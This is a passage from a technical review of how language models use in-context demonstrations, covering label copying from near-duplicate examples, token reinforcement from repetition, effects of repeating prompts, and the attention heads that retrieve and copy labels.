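| No demonstrations | 61.0 | 51.3 | 43.7 | 48.1 |
| Unrelated sentences, random labels | 60.7 | 62.9 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| Nearest sentences, random labels | 58.5 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Both remedies, random labels | 65.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 60.2 |
| Training examples with true labels | 67.9 | 72.6 | 65.9 | 72.1 |

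GPT-J did worse with similar sentences that had random labels than with unrelated ones, as expected if the model copies labels. GPT-NeoX did better with the similar sentences, so the benefit of relevant text seems to have outweighed the harm from wrong labels. Together, the two remedies added 5 to 11 points to the version with the nearest sentences, but they did not help everywhere. With ordinary scoring, GPT-J got 20.5 on a dataset of tweets, compared with 39.5 with no demonstrations.

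Lyu and colleagues also tested the remedies separately. Replacing the labels in the demonstrations with random words improved accuracy, and synonyms improved it further. Random words carry no information about the task, so they probably help by keeping the possible answers out of the prompt. This prevents blind copying as well as copying by matching inputs. Changing the sentences also improved accuracy. This remedy is more specific, because it weakens the match and leaves the labels alone, although more varied demonstrations might help for other reasons. Finally, they switched off the attention heads most responsible for copying. Accuracy improved most for the version with the nearest sentences and least for the one with neighbouring sentences, which supports their explanation.

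These remedies make sense when labels are random, but when they are true, a close match is useful and weakening it discards information. Synonym labels also need words that have a meaning outside the prompt, so they would not work for labels like foo and bar.

### One copy or four

Kossen and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found the copying less impressive. They used film reviews from SST-2 with 10 demonstrations, and included zero, one or four copies of the query. The labels were the usual ones, flipped or arbitrary. Copies were labelled by the same scheme as the other demonstrations, so whenever the prompt contained a copy, a model could score 100% by looking up the copy's label.

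One copy of the test input raised accuracy with flipped and arbitrary labels, but not to 100%. It made no difference with the usual labels, where accuracy was already high. Four copies gave perfect accuracy in all three cases, with almost no variation between models. Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not a nearest-neighbour predictor, which would need only one copy. They consider it sensible not to rely fully on one copy, because any single example might be mislabelled.

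The results differ less than the conclusions do. GPT-J also failed to copy reliably in the earlier test, where it missed 9.2% of answers even with the right label in front of it. Lyu and colleagues emphasised that models copied in most cases, whereas Kossen and colleagues looked for copying in every case. Their designs also differ in several ways:

| | Lyu and colleagues | Kossen and colleagues |
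|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Customer reviews (CR) | Films (SST-2) |
| Demonstrations | 16 | 10 |
| Models | GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, separately | LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models, averaged |
| Scoring | Probability of the review after each label | Probability of each label after the review |
| Label of the copy | True or false | Always consistent with the other demonstrations |

Two of these differences should have made GPT-J and GPT-NeoX less likely to copy. Their one duplicate had more competition from other demonstrations, and when its label was wrong, it also conflicted with the mapping those demonstrations showed. The models still copied its label most of the time. The scoring method, the models and the dataset are therefore likelier reasons for any real difference in the strength of copying. Running the same prompts through the same model with both scoring methods would show how much the scoring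 method affects the measured strength.

The perfect result with four copies may partly reflect a bias towards frequent labels, because adding copies changes the balance of labels as well as the number of matches. If the other demonstrations are evenly split, the copied label makes up about two thirds of all the labels in the prompt.

### When looking up the label is a mistake

Copying from an exact duplicate is a good policy if the labels are more reliable than the model's own judgement. Suppose the labels in a prompt are right 95% of the time and GPT-J, left to itself, is right 84.4% of the time. If their errors are independent, there are two ways for them to disagree:

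- The label is right and the model is wrong: 0.95 × 0.156 = 14.8% of cases.
- The label is wrong and the model is right: 0.05 × 0.844 = 4.2% of cases.

The label is then right in 78% of disagreements, so the model should follow it. In the planted-duplicate test, half of the duplicates had wrong labels, but the model had no way to detect that. A model that is right 97% of the time should keep its own answer, because the label would be right in only 37% of disagreements. Better models therefore gain less from copying on tasks they can already do, though this does not apply when the labels are arbitrary.

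When a demonstration is only a near-duplicate of the query, as in the example of the battery that lasted for weeks, its label may be correct for the demonstration but wrong for the query. *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that only 30.9% of the demonstrations retrieved by similarity had the same true label as the test input.

*The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the task was to read five utterances from a conversation and predict the next "dialogue act", such as a question or an offer. The example most similar to the test input often comes from one step earlier in the same conversation and shares three or four of the five utterances. Its label is the previous act, which is the right answer only if the next act is of the same kind.

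Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two models with 7 billion parameters each, received four retrieved demonstrations, with earlier examples from the same conversation either allowed or excluded. When the dialogue act changed in AMI, a collection of meetings, the models wrongly predicted the previous act 34% to 38% of the time with those examples allowed, compared with 10% to 15% with them excluded. In SGD, a collection of conversations about tasks such as bookings, this copying rate changed by no more than 5 percentage points.

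Overall accuracy hardly revealed the change in AMI. The effect on the total is

Δ = π Δ_same + (1 − π) Δ_changed

where π is the share of cases in which the act stays the same, and the other two terms are the changes in accuracy for each kind of case. Copying makes Δ_same positive and Δ_changed negative, so they partly cancel. In AMI, where π is 0.232, overall accuracy rose by only 2.0 points for Mistral and 3.6 for Qwen.

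Both models were very bad at the AMI task. With demonstrations, they were right 9% to 16% of the time, while always repeating the previous act would have scored 23.2%. Copying is a reasonable fallback for a model that can rarely predict the answer, so a stronger model might copy much less. The labels also explain only part of the effect, since showing the earlier utterances without labels still raised the probability of the right answer when the act stayed the same.

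The practical solution is to keep closely related examples out of the pool. Excluding the test conversation did not detectably lower accuracy in SGD. A similarity threshold is simpler but less precise. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) removed examples whose similarity to a test question exceeded 0.90 out of 1, but the nearest remaining example for questions in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still had an average similarity of 0.864. A threshold like this removes repeated text, but it doesn't test whether the same answer applies to both questions. Malu and colleagues also found that training on close neighbours increased blind copying.

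### How much of the benefit a lookup could provide

Retrieval often helps because the neighbours' labels are good guesses at the test input's label. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tested this with a nearest-neighbour baseline that excluded exact duplicates. A vote among the retrieved labels recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that retrieval gave Mistral-7B on two political-text tasks. The model's advantage over the vote was largest when the leading labels had similar support, and it disappeared when all the neighbours had the same label.

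The vote shows that a lookup would be enough for most of the gain, though the model might reach the same answers in another way. Changing the labels gives more direct evidence. The retrieved examples were given reassigned labels, while the written definitions remained correct. On reports of political violence, Mistral's weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, fell from 0.774 to 0.455. Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 0.806 to 0.430, so the larger model depended on the labels at least as much.

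*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with conventional classifiers trained on the same demonstrations. On average, the language models behaved more like nearest-neighbour classifiers than like logistic regression, which fits a single rule to all the examples. When the demonstrations were less relevant, the language models did better than either classifier, probably because they could use knowledge from pretraining.

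### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

The advantage of choosing similar examples can shrink as prompts get longer. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) compared random examples with examples retrieved by word overlap. On Banking-77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 categories, retrieval beat random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration but by only 4.9 with 1,500.

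A long random prompt is likely to contain close matches even without retrieval. Banking-77 has 10,003 training examples, so each has about a 15% chance of appearing in a random selection of 1,500. The chance that at least one of the query's ten nearest neighbours appears is about 80%. As a retrieved prompt grows, it also has to include less similar examples.

Bertsch and colleagues think long prompts help mainly because the model can pick out relevant examples, and less because it combines all of them into a better rule. They tested this with an attention mask that let the query attend to every demonstration but limited each demonstration to nearby blocks and the opening one. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of the accuracy of full attention. Once blocks were large enough, adding more of them improved accuracy considerably. With blocks of fewer than 10 examples,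 accuracy was close to zero, so demonstrations still had to attend to some of the others, as in the experiments with narrow windows.

This is consistent with the model looking up a label, but it doesn't show that the model copies the label of a single close match. A prompt with 1,500 random examples has about 19 per Banking-77 category, and the model could combine evidence from all of them. Changing only the nearest example's label would help distinguish these possibilities.

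Other results on long prompts are mixed. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025), choosing similar examples for TREC, a question-classification task, brought almost no further improvement after 50 demonstrations, while random selection kept improving up to 200. But *Refract ICL* (2025) found that retrieving similar examples kept a clear advantage with thousands of demonstrations in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its tasks included translation and picking out details from requests. On such tasks, a close example may stay useful in longer prompts because it offers wording to reuse as well as a label.

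## What happens as the same text is repeated more times

LLaMA-7B gives "A" a probability of 0.03 after "Answer is", but almost 1 if the prompt already contains "Answer is A" many times. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) call this effect token reinforcement. Each time two tokens occur together in the context, the model becomes more likely to predict the second after the first. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, they argue that in-context learning relies on this effect.

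Yan and colleagues tested eleven OPT and LLaMA models with between 125 million and 65 billion parameters. After ten repeats of a sentence, every model gave it a much higher probability, even when the sentence was a string of random tokens.

### From a repeated demonstration to an ordinary prompt

Yan and colleagues divide a demonstration into four parts: F_I, the words that introduce the input (such as "Input:"), the input x, F_O, the words that introduce the answer (such as "Answer:"), and the label y. M stands for the probability that the model gives to a label. When a prompt contains the same demonstration K times and then its input once more, the formula is

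P_rep = M(y | F_I x₁ F_O y₁ … F_I x₁ F_O y₁ F_I x₁ F_O)

For ordinary in-context learning, with K different demonstrations and a query x, it is

P_ICL = M(y | F_I x₁ F_O y₁ … F_I x_K F_O y_K F_I x F_O)

The second formula has the same form as the first, but its inputs change. F_I and F_O still recur in every demonstration, and a label recurs whenever two demonstrations share it. If every input is x₁ and every label is y₁, the two formulas are identical. A prompt that repeats a set of demonstrations before a new query falls between the two, because each demonstration has an exact copy in the prompt but the query does not.

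Yan and colleagues therefore describe in-context learning as a competition between links. In the prompt with four reviews, the words before the label have been followed by foo twice and by bar twice, so they favour neither. "Battery" and "died" have each occurred once with bar, so both favour bar for the review of the battery that died in a month. "Battery" also favours bar for the review of the battery that lasted for weeks, where the right answer is foo.

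Both kinds of label copying fit this description. Blind copying would come from the link between "Answer:" and a label, and input-matched copying from the links between the words of an input and its label. More copies should strengthen both kinds of link, which agrees with the finding that accuracy was perfect with four exact matches for the query but not with one. The description is less helpful for a complaint such as "My parcel never came", which shares no informative words with d2 or d3. A model that labels it bar must be using more than links between words, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only surface patterns.

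### Which words have to repeat

Yan and colleagues tested how much of a demonstration has to recur. They took random sentences, kept some tokens fixed and replaced the rest with new random tokens in each of 20 copies. In their example, "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red", only the second word changes. Demonstrations similarly share a format but have different inputs.

| What stays the same | Effect on the probability of the fixed tokens |
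|---|---|
| One token | Rises with repetition |
| Two adjacent tokens | Rises from 0 to about 0.4 within several repeats |
| Two tokens with others between them | Rises from 0 to about 0.2, almost regardless of the distance |
| Four tokens | Rises more than with two |

Blind copying relies on the link between "Answer:" and the label, which is stronger because the two are adjacent. Each link between a word in the input and the label is weaker, but a long input has many of them. This may be why a close match can outweigh a label that appears more often in the prompt.

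Reinforcement was stronger in larger models, particularly between tokens that were not adjacent. Yan and colleagues trace reinforcement to repetition in ordinary text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again, so a model that gives repeated words higher probability predicts such text better. When they stopped each token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the one just before it, reinforcement between adjacent tokens became about ten times weaker.

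### Learning the format and learning a false link

Reinforcement can teach a model what form an answer should take. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B demonstrations from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, but replaced the questions and the text of the options with random tokens. The model was still about as likely as before to answer with one of the letters A to D. That probability fell sharply when they varied the option names and the word "Answer:" across demonstrations, using substitutes such as "I." and "Reply". The repeated formatting was therefore enough to show the model what an answer looks like, much as Min and colleagues had concluded from experiments with random labels.

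The same process can favour a particular answer. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues moved the correct option to position D in every demonstration. The correct answers to the test questions were evenly split among A, B, C and D. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Demonstrations | Answer is D, balanced prompt | Answer is D, all-D prompt | Answer is A, B or C, balanced prompt | Answer is A, B or C, all-D prompt |
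|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.65 | 58.71 | 63.74 | 64.80 |
| 2 | 60.00 | 66.20 | 64.56 | 62.03 |
| 3 | 59.30 | 71.35 | 64.17 | 61.17 |
| 4 | 59.88 | 75.67 | 64.44 | 59.10 |
| 5 | 59.53 | 77.19 | 64.37 | 58.05 |

A single D had no such effect, but each additional D made the model favour D more. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains on D questions almost cancelled the losses on the others. With the four letters weighted equally, accuracy was 63.2% for the balanced prompt with five demonstrations and 62.8% for the all-D prompt, so the shift would not have been visible from the average alone. As with the prompts in which every label was cat, the model could also have inferred a rule, since five Ds in a row are some evidence that the next answer is D.

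In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues added a phrase such as "Please kindly provide your answer" to each demonstration whose answer was D and to every test question. With one demonstration, the phrase raised accuracy on questions whose answer was D from 59.65% to 63.63% and lowered accuracy on the others from 63.74% to 61.21%. This result is harder than the first to explain as a sensible inference about the order of answers, because the model had apparently linked a meaningless phrase to a letter.

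However, this false link did not grow stronger with more demonstrations. The gain on D questions fell from 4.0 points with one demonstration to 2.1 with five, although a longer prompt would usually pair the phrase with D more often. Competition from other links might explain the decline, but it could explain almost any result unless the theory also predicts how strong each link is.

### Repeating questions and whole prompts

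Leviathan and colleagues found that, without step-by-step reasoning, repeating a prompt usually raised accuracy and never significantly lowered it. This suggests that repetition does more than strengthen misleading links. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the 25th name in a list of 50, repeating the prompt raised accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. This task requires the model to copy the right name from the list.

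The benefit mostly disappeared when models reasoned step by step before answering. In 28 tests with reasoning, repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) gives some direct evidence that restating the question helps. Inserting a restatement into failed attempts at school mathematics problems raised the share of correct answers by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points for two reasoning models, but not for a base model without reasoning training.

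Repeating only a question has been less successful. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on three sets of reading questions, with the question appearing one, three or five times. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama-3.1 on questions without a passage, and no difference was statistically significant. In most settings with a passage, the question came after it, so the question's tokens could already attend to the whole passage and a second copy could add little.

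That can't be the whole explanation. Shaier and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passage, which let the passage tokens attend to the question, and accuracy stayed about the same. One of the datasets had little room for improvement, with scores of 88% or more whenever the passage was present, but the other two had more room.

Repeating instructions gave a similar result. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) tested seven models on medical multiple-choice questions, with instructions for how to set out their reasoning. When the instructions were given twice, the models followed them slightly more often, but accuracy stayed at 60.21%.

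Repetition also helped newer models on tasks with images. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both an image and the question about it, and the average score over 12 benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points for all 12 models they tested. For the nine models with public weights, repeating both gave an average gain of 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for repeating the question alone. Only the second copy of the image can attend to the question. However, a blank second image also helped some models, which suggests that repetition helps both by showing the image again and by adding tokens that allow more computation.

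These results do not seem to involve labelled demonstrations. The sample prompts from Leviathan and colleagues contain none, and Shaier and colleagues describe prompts made of a question and, in most settings, a passage. A repeated multiple-choice question contains the letters A to D, but none of them is marked as correct.

### Repeating examples instead of adding new ones

Several researchers have repeated labelled examples to separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of more information. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) did this with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. Its figures are for short test passages.

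| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five short examples | 69.8% |
| The same five, twice | 69.6% |
| Ten different short examples | 71.4% |
| Five long examples | 70.7% |

Showing each example twice made almost no difference, while adding five new ones raised the score by 1.6 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that the benefit of ten examples came from their content. Repeating every answer also did no apparent harm.

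*From Compression to Expression* (2025) found the same pattern: accuracy rose with new examples and stayed about the same with repeated ones. The paper also provides a way to see why, using a simplified transformer with one layer of attention. In that model, the query's vector after attention is an average of one term from each demonstration and one from the query itself:

h = (a₁ + … + a_K + a_q) / (K + 1)

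If each demonstration appears m times, this becomes

h = (m(a₁ + … + a_K) + a_q) / (mK + 1)

Take five demonstrations that each appear twice. The query's own term now has a weight of 1/11 instead of 1/6, exactly as it would with ten different demonstrations. But the random variation does not shrink in the same way. If each demonstration's term varies independently with variance σ², together they contribute:

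- 5σ²/36, or 0.14σ², when five demonstrations appear once
- 20σ²/121, or 0.17σ², when the same five appear twice
- 10σ²/121, or 0.08σ², with ten different demonstrations

In this simplified model, repetition gives the demonstrations more weight without making them more representative of the task. This could help only if they had too little weight before. Real transformers have many layers and weight tokens unequally, so the model is only a rough guide to their behavior.

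The results for labelled images show both possibilities. *VL-ICL Bench* repeated each example up to four times when testing Qwen-VL-Chat. "One-shot" means the smallest set of examples in each task, and the figures are accuracy percentages.

| Copies of each example | Naming objects, one-shot | Naming objects, four-shot | Counting objects, one-shot | Counting objects, two-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
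| 1 | 0.5 | 58.0 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| 2 | 41.0 | 54.5 | 25.5 | 30.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 19.5 | 31.5 |

The jump in one-shot naming is weaker evidence than it seems that repetition helps a model connect a name with an object, because each task involved only two made-up names. A model that picked one at random would be right about half the time, so much of the rise from 0.5% could come from learning to answer with the made-up names at all, which is the format effect that Yan and colleagues describe. The best score was 62.5%, so the model may also have learned something about which name goes with which object, but not a great deal.

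Accuracy on one-shot counting fell steadily with more repetition. Copying could explain this, because the prompt repeated the same number up to four times and the model may have given that number for other pictures. The accuracy figures don't show whether its wrong answers matched the repeated number, which would settle the question. With two examples, repetition raised accuracy instead. Scores without repetition varied by a few points between runs, so only the largest changes in these columns deserve much weight. Effects were mixed in a third task, working out an unknown arithmetic operation. That task had only 60 test questions, so a change of 5 points is a difference of three questions.

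More repetition seems more likely to hurt performance. *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack* (2024) included a set of examples several times in one prompt, by analogy with training for several epochs, or passes over the data. Performance rose at first and then dipped. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) padded the prompt with extra copies of a demonstration chosen to suit the problem. Performance eventually fell below the baseline, and the paper concludes that length alone can cause this.

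That conclusion is too strong, because extra copies of a demonstration repeat its answer as well as making the prompt longer, so copying could account for some of the decline. The same experiment also used demonstrations of unrelated problems as padding, but those contain answers too. Padding without answers, like the full stops that Leviathan and colleagues used, would be a better control.

*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) duplicated training examples when a dataset had too few to fill the context window. A change in accuracy between a shorter and a longer prompt could then come from the length, the duplicates or both.

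### Whether the repeated label makes the difference

These results may differ because a repeated demonstration contains an answer to copy and a repeated question does not. That would explain why repeating the whole prompt never significantly lowered performance when models did not use reasoning, while one-shot counting got worse and many copies of a well-chosen demonstration lowered performance. LLaMA's collapse on long repeated prompts also fits this explanation, but the prompts' length could explain it equally well.

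Repeating examples doesn't always hurt performance. GPT-3 did about as well when every example appeared twice, plain repetition slightly raised LLaMA's average accuracy, and repeated examples improved two-shot counting. Repeating questions and instructions, which contain no labels, had no reliable effect on accuracy, so the absence of a label isn't enough to make repetition useful.

A narrower version of the idea, that repeating demonstrations is harmful when it favours one answer over the others, explains the results better. Doubling a balanced set strengthens the link between "Answer:" and every label equally, so no label gains an advantage at a new query. The model could still copy the label when predicting the answer in the second copy of each demonstration, but the user never sees those predictions. Repeating a single example strengthens the link to only one answer. This would explain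 why repetition hurt one-shot counting but not two-shot counting, and why GPT-3 was unaffected. It doesn't explain the dip after several passes through a whole set of examples, which prompt length may explain better.

Another explanation involves attention rather than labels. When Leviathan and colleagues repeated a multiple-choice prompt, the second copy of the options could attend to the question even if the question came after the options. Repetition helped more in that order than when the question came first, as this explanation predicts. A query at the end of a prompt can already attend to every demonstration, so repeating the demonstrations gives it less new information.

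Repeating a prompt that contains demonstrations would help separate these explanations. One version would keep the labels in both copies. Another would replace each label in the first copy with a neutral word, which keeps the length and almost all of the text the same. If the version with neutral words gave better answers to the query, the extra labels would be harmful. If both versions improved equally on a single copy, the benefit would have to come from the repeated text.

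## The attention heads that find and copy a label

To learn how a label gets from a demonstration to the answer, which accuracy alone can't show, researchers have traced information between tokens and switched off the attention heads that carry it.

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head. Suppose a prompt contains the battery review d3 twice, each time as "The battery died in a week. Label: bar". When the model reaches "battery" in the second copy, it can predict "died" in three steps:

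1. In an early layer, a head copies information from each token into the token after it. The vector at the first "died" now records that "battery" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "battery" with these records and finds a match at the first "died".
3. The head attends to that "died" and makes it more likely as the next token.

This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first "died" and the second "battery" share no information until a head in an earlier layer has done the first step.

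Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by what it does when a sequence of random tokens appears twice. It must have two properties:

- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to earlier tokens that came after the current token or after the same recent tokens.
- **Copying.** The head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability.

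Because the tokens are random, a model can't predict the second half from its knowledge of language.

A label is harder to copy than the word "died" because the token before the label is a colon in every demonstration. A head that matched only the colon would find a match at all four labels, and this blind copying would not favour the label of d3. To copy the right label, the head has to match something more, such as earlier words or a summary of the review that the model has built by the time it reaches the colon.

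Attending to a token doesn't prove that a head copies it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used a stronger test on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over a drink, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. Early in training, Pythia models tend to prefer John, the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that contributed to this error and replaced only what those heads read at the first "John" with what they read at that position in a prompt with the other name there. In all four models, the heads' output shifted towards the substituted name. The same test would work for repeated demonstrations, with a label in place of the name.

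Models usually have several induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using repeated random sequences with a total length of 128 tokens. Switching off one head may therefore have little effect even if copying matters a great deal.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models have two kinds of copying heads. Token-level heads copy one token at a time, while concept-level heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even when the word has several tokens.

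To find the concept-level heads, Feucht and colleagues used words such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by the word, then the same string again followed by "w". An altered prompt had a different first half, with no "waxwing" to copy. They took each head's output just before the final "w" in the original prompt and inserted it into the altered one. If "ax" became more likely, the head was carrying information about a token two places ahead. To find token-level heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token.

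They then switched off each group of heads in Llama-2-7B by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. The model had to continue lists of words in several ways:

| Task | Without the top token-level heads | Without the top concept-level heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Still works | Accuracy falls |

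A model can still copy English words after either change because both kinds of head can copy them. With 32 token-level heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied word for word. Llama-3-8B similarly rewrote a loop in computer code as a shorter, equivalent expression. The results for Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B resembled those for Llama-2-7B, but switching off token-level heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B.

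These experiments did not use labelled demonstrations, but they suggest that the choice of labels affects how a model copies them. Concept-level heads could carry the meaning of the word "negative", so a model without its token-level heads might still copy the word, or produce "bad" instead. Labels such as foo and bar probably depend more on token-level copying.

### Matching the class of an input

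A head can also match inputs that have no words in common. Olsson and colleagues studied a model with 13 billion parameters on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on the numbers from lines of the right category, compared with roughly 25% if it had attended equally to all four categories. The same head passed the test with random tokens, so it met their definition of an induction head. Their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones.

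*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found similar heads by giving models incorrect demonstrations in which all inputs of one class had the same wrong label. In a task with plants, sports and animals, when the input was "beet", some heads in the later layers attended to the wrong labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". Halawi and colleagues selected the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly. On average, these heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, while sets of five random heads had an average difference of about zero.

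Switching off the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell only slightly, and switching off random heads barely reduced the gap. Halawi and colleagues had chosen the five heads using only the simple task, so the effect across these datasets shows that the heads' role was not specific to one dataset.

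False induction heads get their name from the false labels they copy. But if every plant in the prompt has the label "sport", copying "sport" for another plant also follows the prompt's input-label mapping. Copying is a shortcut when the head looks up a repeated example by matching the wording of d3, but not when it applies the mapping by matching one complaint with another.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe this kind of matching as a three-step process in Llama 3 and Falcon models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters:

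1. The token just before each label, such as a colon, collects information about the input.
2. Attention copies this information into the label's own vector.
3. At the query, attention retrieves labels whose inputs resemble the query.

The second step happened to the same extent whether a label was right or wrong, so a mislabelled demonstration is as available for retrieval as a correctly labelled one. In the third step, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to labels did not favour the correct ones. Cho and colleagues think these heads bias the answer towards frequent labels. If so, blind copying occurs alongside the more selective kind.

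They also tested how much the third step matters in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. When they stopped the token before the answer from attending to any of the demonstrations' labels, accuracy was still 58.3%. Information from the demonstrations must therefore have reached the answer in other ways. The model may have already predicted labels at the earlier colons, and it could then have used those predictions at the final colon.

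Copying also can't explain how a model gives a correct label that none of the demonstrations contains. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy falls sharply in this case, but usually not to zero. The model must be using what it has learned about words such as "positive" and "negative". This would not work with arbitrary labels, because nothing would lead a model to answer "foo" if "foo" is not in the prompt.

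### A memory at the label tokens

Andrew Gao and William Gao give the most detailed account of this process in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied prompts with two classes, up to twelve demonstrations and mostly arbitrary labels. Their main models were versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B without instruction training.

They found that each label token works like an entry in a memory, with a key for finding it and a value to retrieve. The value is the label itself. The key is the class of the sentence before it. In the prompt with four reviews, the memory looks like this:

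| Demonstration | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d1, warm and funny film | Praise | foo |
| d2, cold soup | Complaint | bar |
| d3, dead battery | Complaint | bar |
| d4, lovely view | Praise | foo |

In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers write the keys by attending from each label back to the words of its sentence. Other heads compute the class of the query. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare this class with the keys and retrieve the labels whose keys match. If the query is another complaint, they retrieve bar from both d2 and d3. Later parts of the model turn the retrieved labels into a prediction.

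Gao and Gao tested this account by changing one part of a prompt and measuring the effect on the model's margin. The margin is the natural log of the correct label's probability minus the natural log of the other label's probability, measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7, so a margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

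They also took internal vectors from the changed prompt and inserted them at the same places in the original. If this reproduced much of the change, those vectors carried the information responsible for it. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Change to the prompt | Change in the margin | What carried the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 nats | Values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% |
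| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 nats | Label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried −2.35 |
| Replace one sentence with another of the same class | +0.08 nats | No part tested carried more than 0.06 in either direction |

The experiments used different prompts, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. The best evidence that the label token stores two separate things comes from the eight reader heads with the most selective attention. When the labels changed, inserting these heads' new values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while inserting their new keys moved it in the wrong direction, by +0.56 nats. When a sentence changed class, inserting the new keys moved the margin by −0.55 nats, while inserting the new values moved it by only +0.10 nats.

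The other models gave similar results, though the effects were not always of similar size. Exchanging the labels changed the margin by −5.55 nats in SmolLM3 and −4.92 in Llama. Changing the class of one sentence had much smaller effects, −0.33 and −0.23 nats, though these were measured on more prompts.

Gao and Gao's conclusion that only the class of a sentence affects the answer is stronger than their 0.08-nat result supports. A replacement complaint should sometimes be more like the query than the original was and sometimes less, so the average change could be close to zero even if the wording mattered. The results varied enough to suggest that it did. Their 95% interval of −0.07 to +0.23 nats over 168 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 1 nat across individual prompts. The class still had a much larger and more consistent effect.

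The experiment also provides little evidence about duplicates, because its prompts repeated labels but not whole demonstrations. No demonstration sentence, whether original or replacement, exactly matched the query.

### How attention is divided among matches

A reader chooses among labels by giving each one a score and converting the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax. If the score of label i is sᵢ, its weight is

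e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N))

Suppose there are 16 demonstrations and one matches the query. If its label scores 3 and the other 15 labels score 0, the match receives

e³ / (e³ + 15) = 20.1 / 35.1 = 57%

of the attention. With two matches, the share is 40.2 / 54.2 = 74%, and with four it is 87%. In this example, a second match makes a considerable difference, which is consistent with the finding of Kossen and colleagues that models copied more reliably from four copies of the query than from one. A longer prompt weakens a single match. Among 100 demonstrations, it would receive only 17%.

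Real heads can also attend to tokens other than labels, especially the attention sink at the start of the prompt. If the sink also scored 3, one match among 16 would receive 36% instead of 57%. Gao and Gao include this in their formula for a reader's total attention to matching labels:

m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + r)

In the formula, n is the number of matching labels, N is the number of demonstrations, L is how far a match scores above the other labels, and r accounts for the attention sink and all other tokens. The estimates of L and r for each head come from prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula's predictions were within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. They were also fairly accurate for prompts with one demonstration per class.

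The formula failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations, where it predicted too much attention to the matches for more than 90% of heads, with a median error of 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. Each head's total attention to the matches barely changed with the number of matches. One Qwen reader gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine, so its average per match fell from 3.0% to 2.1%. The sink's share was also nearly constant, at 34% to 36% for the most selective Qwen readers.

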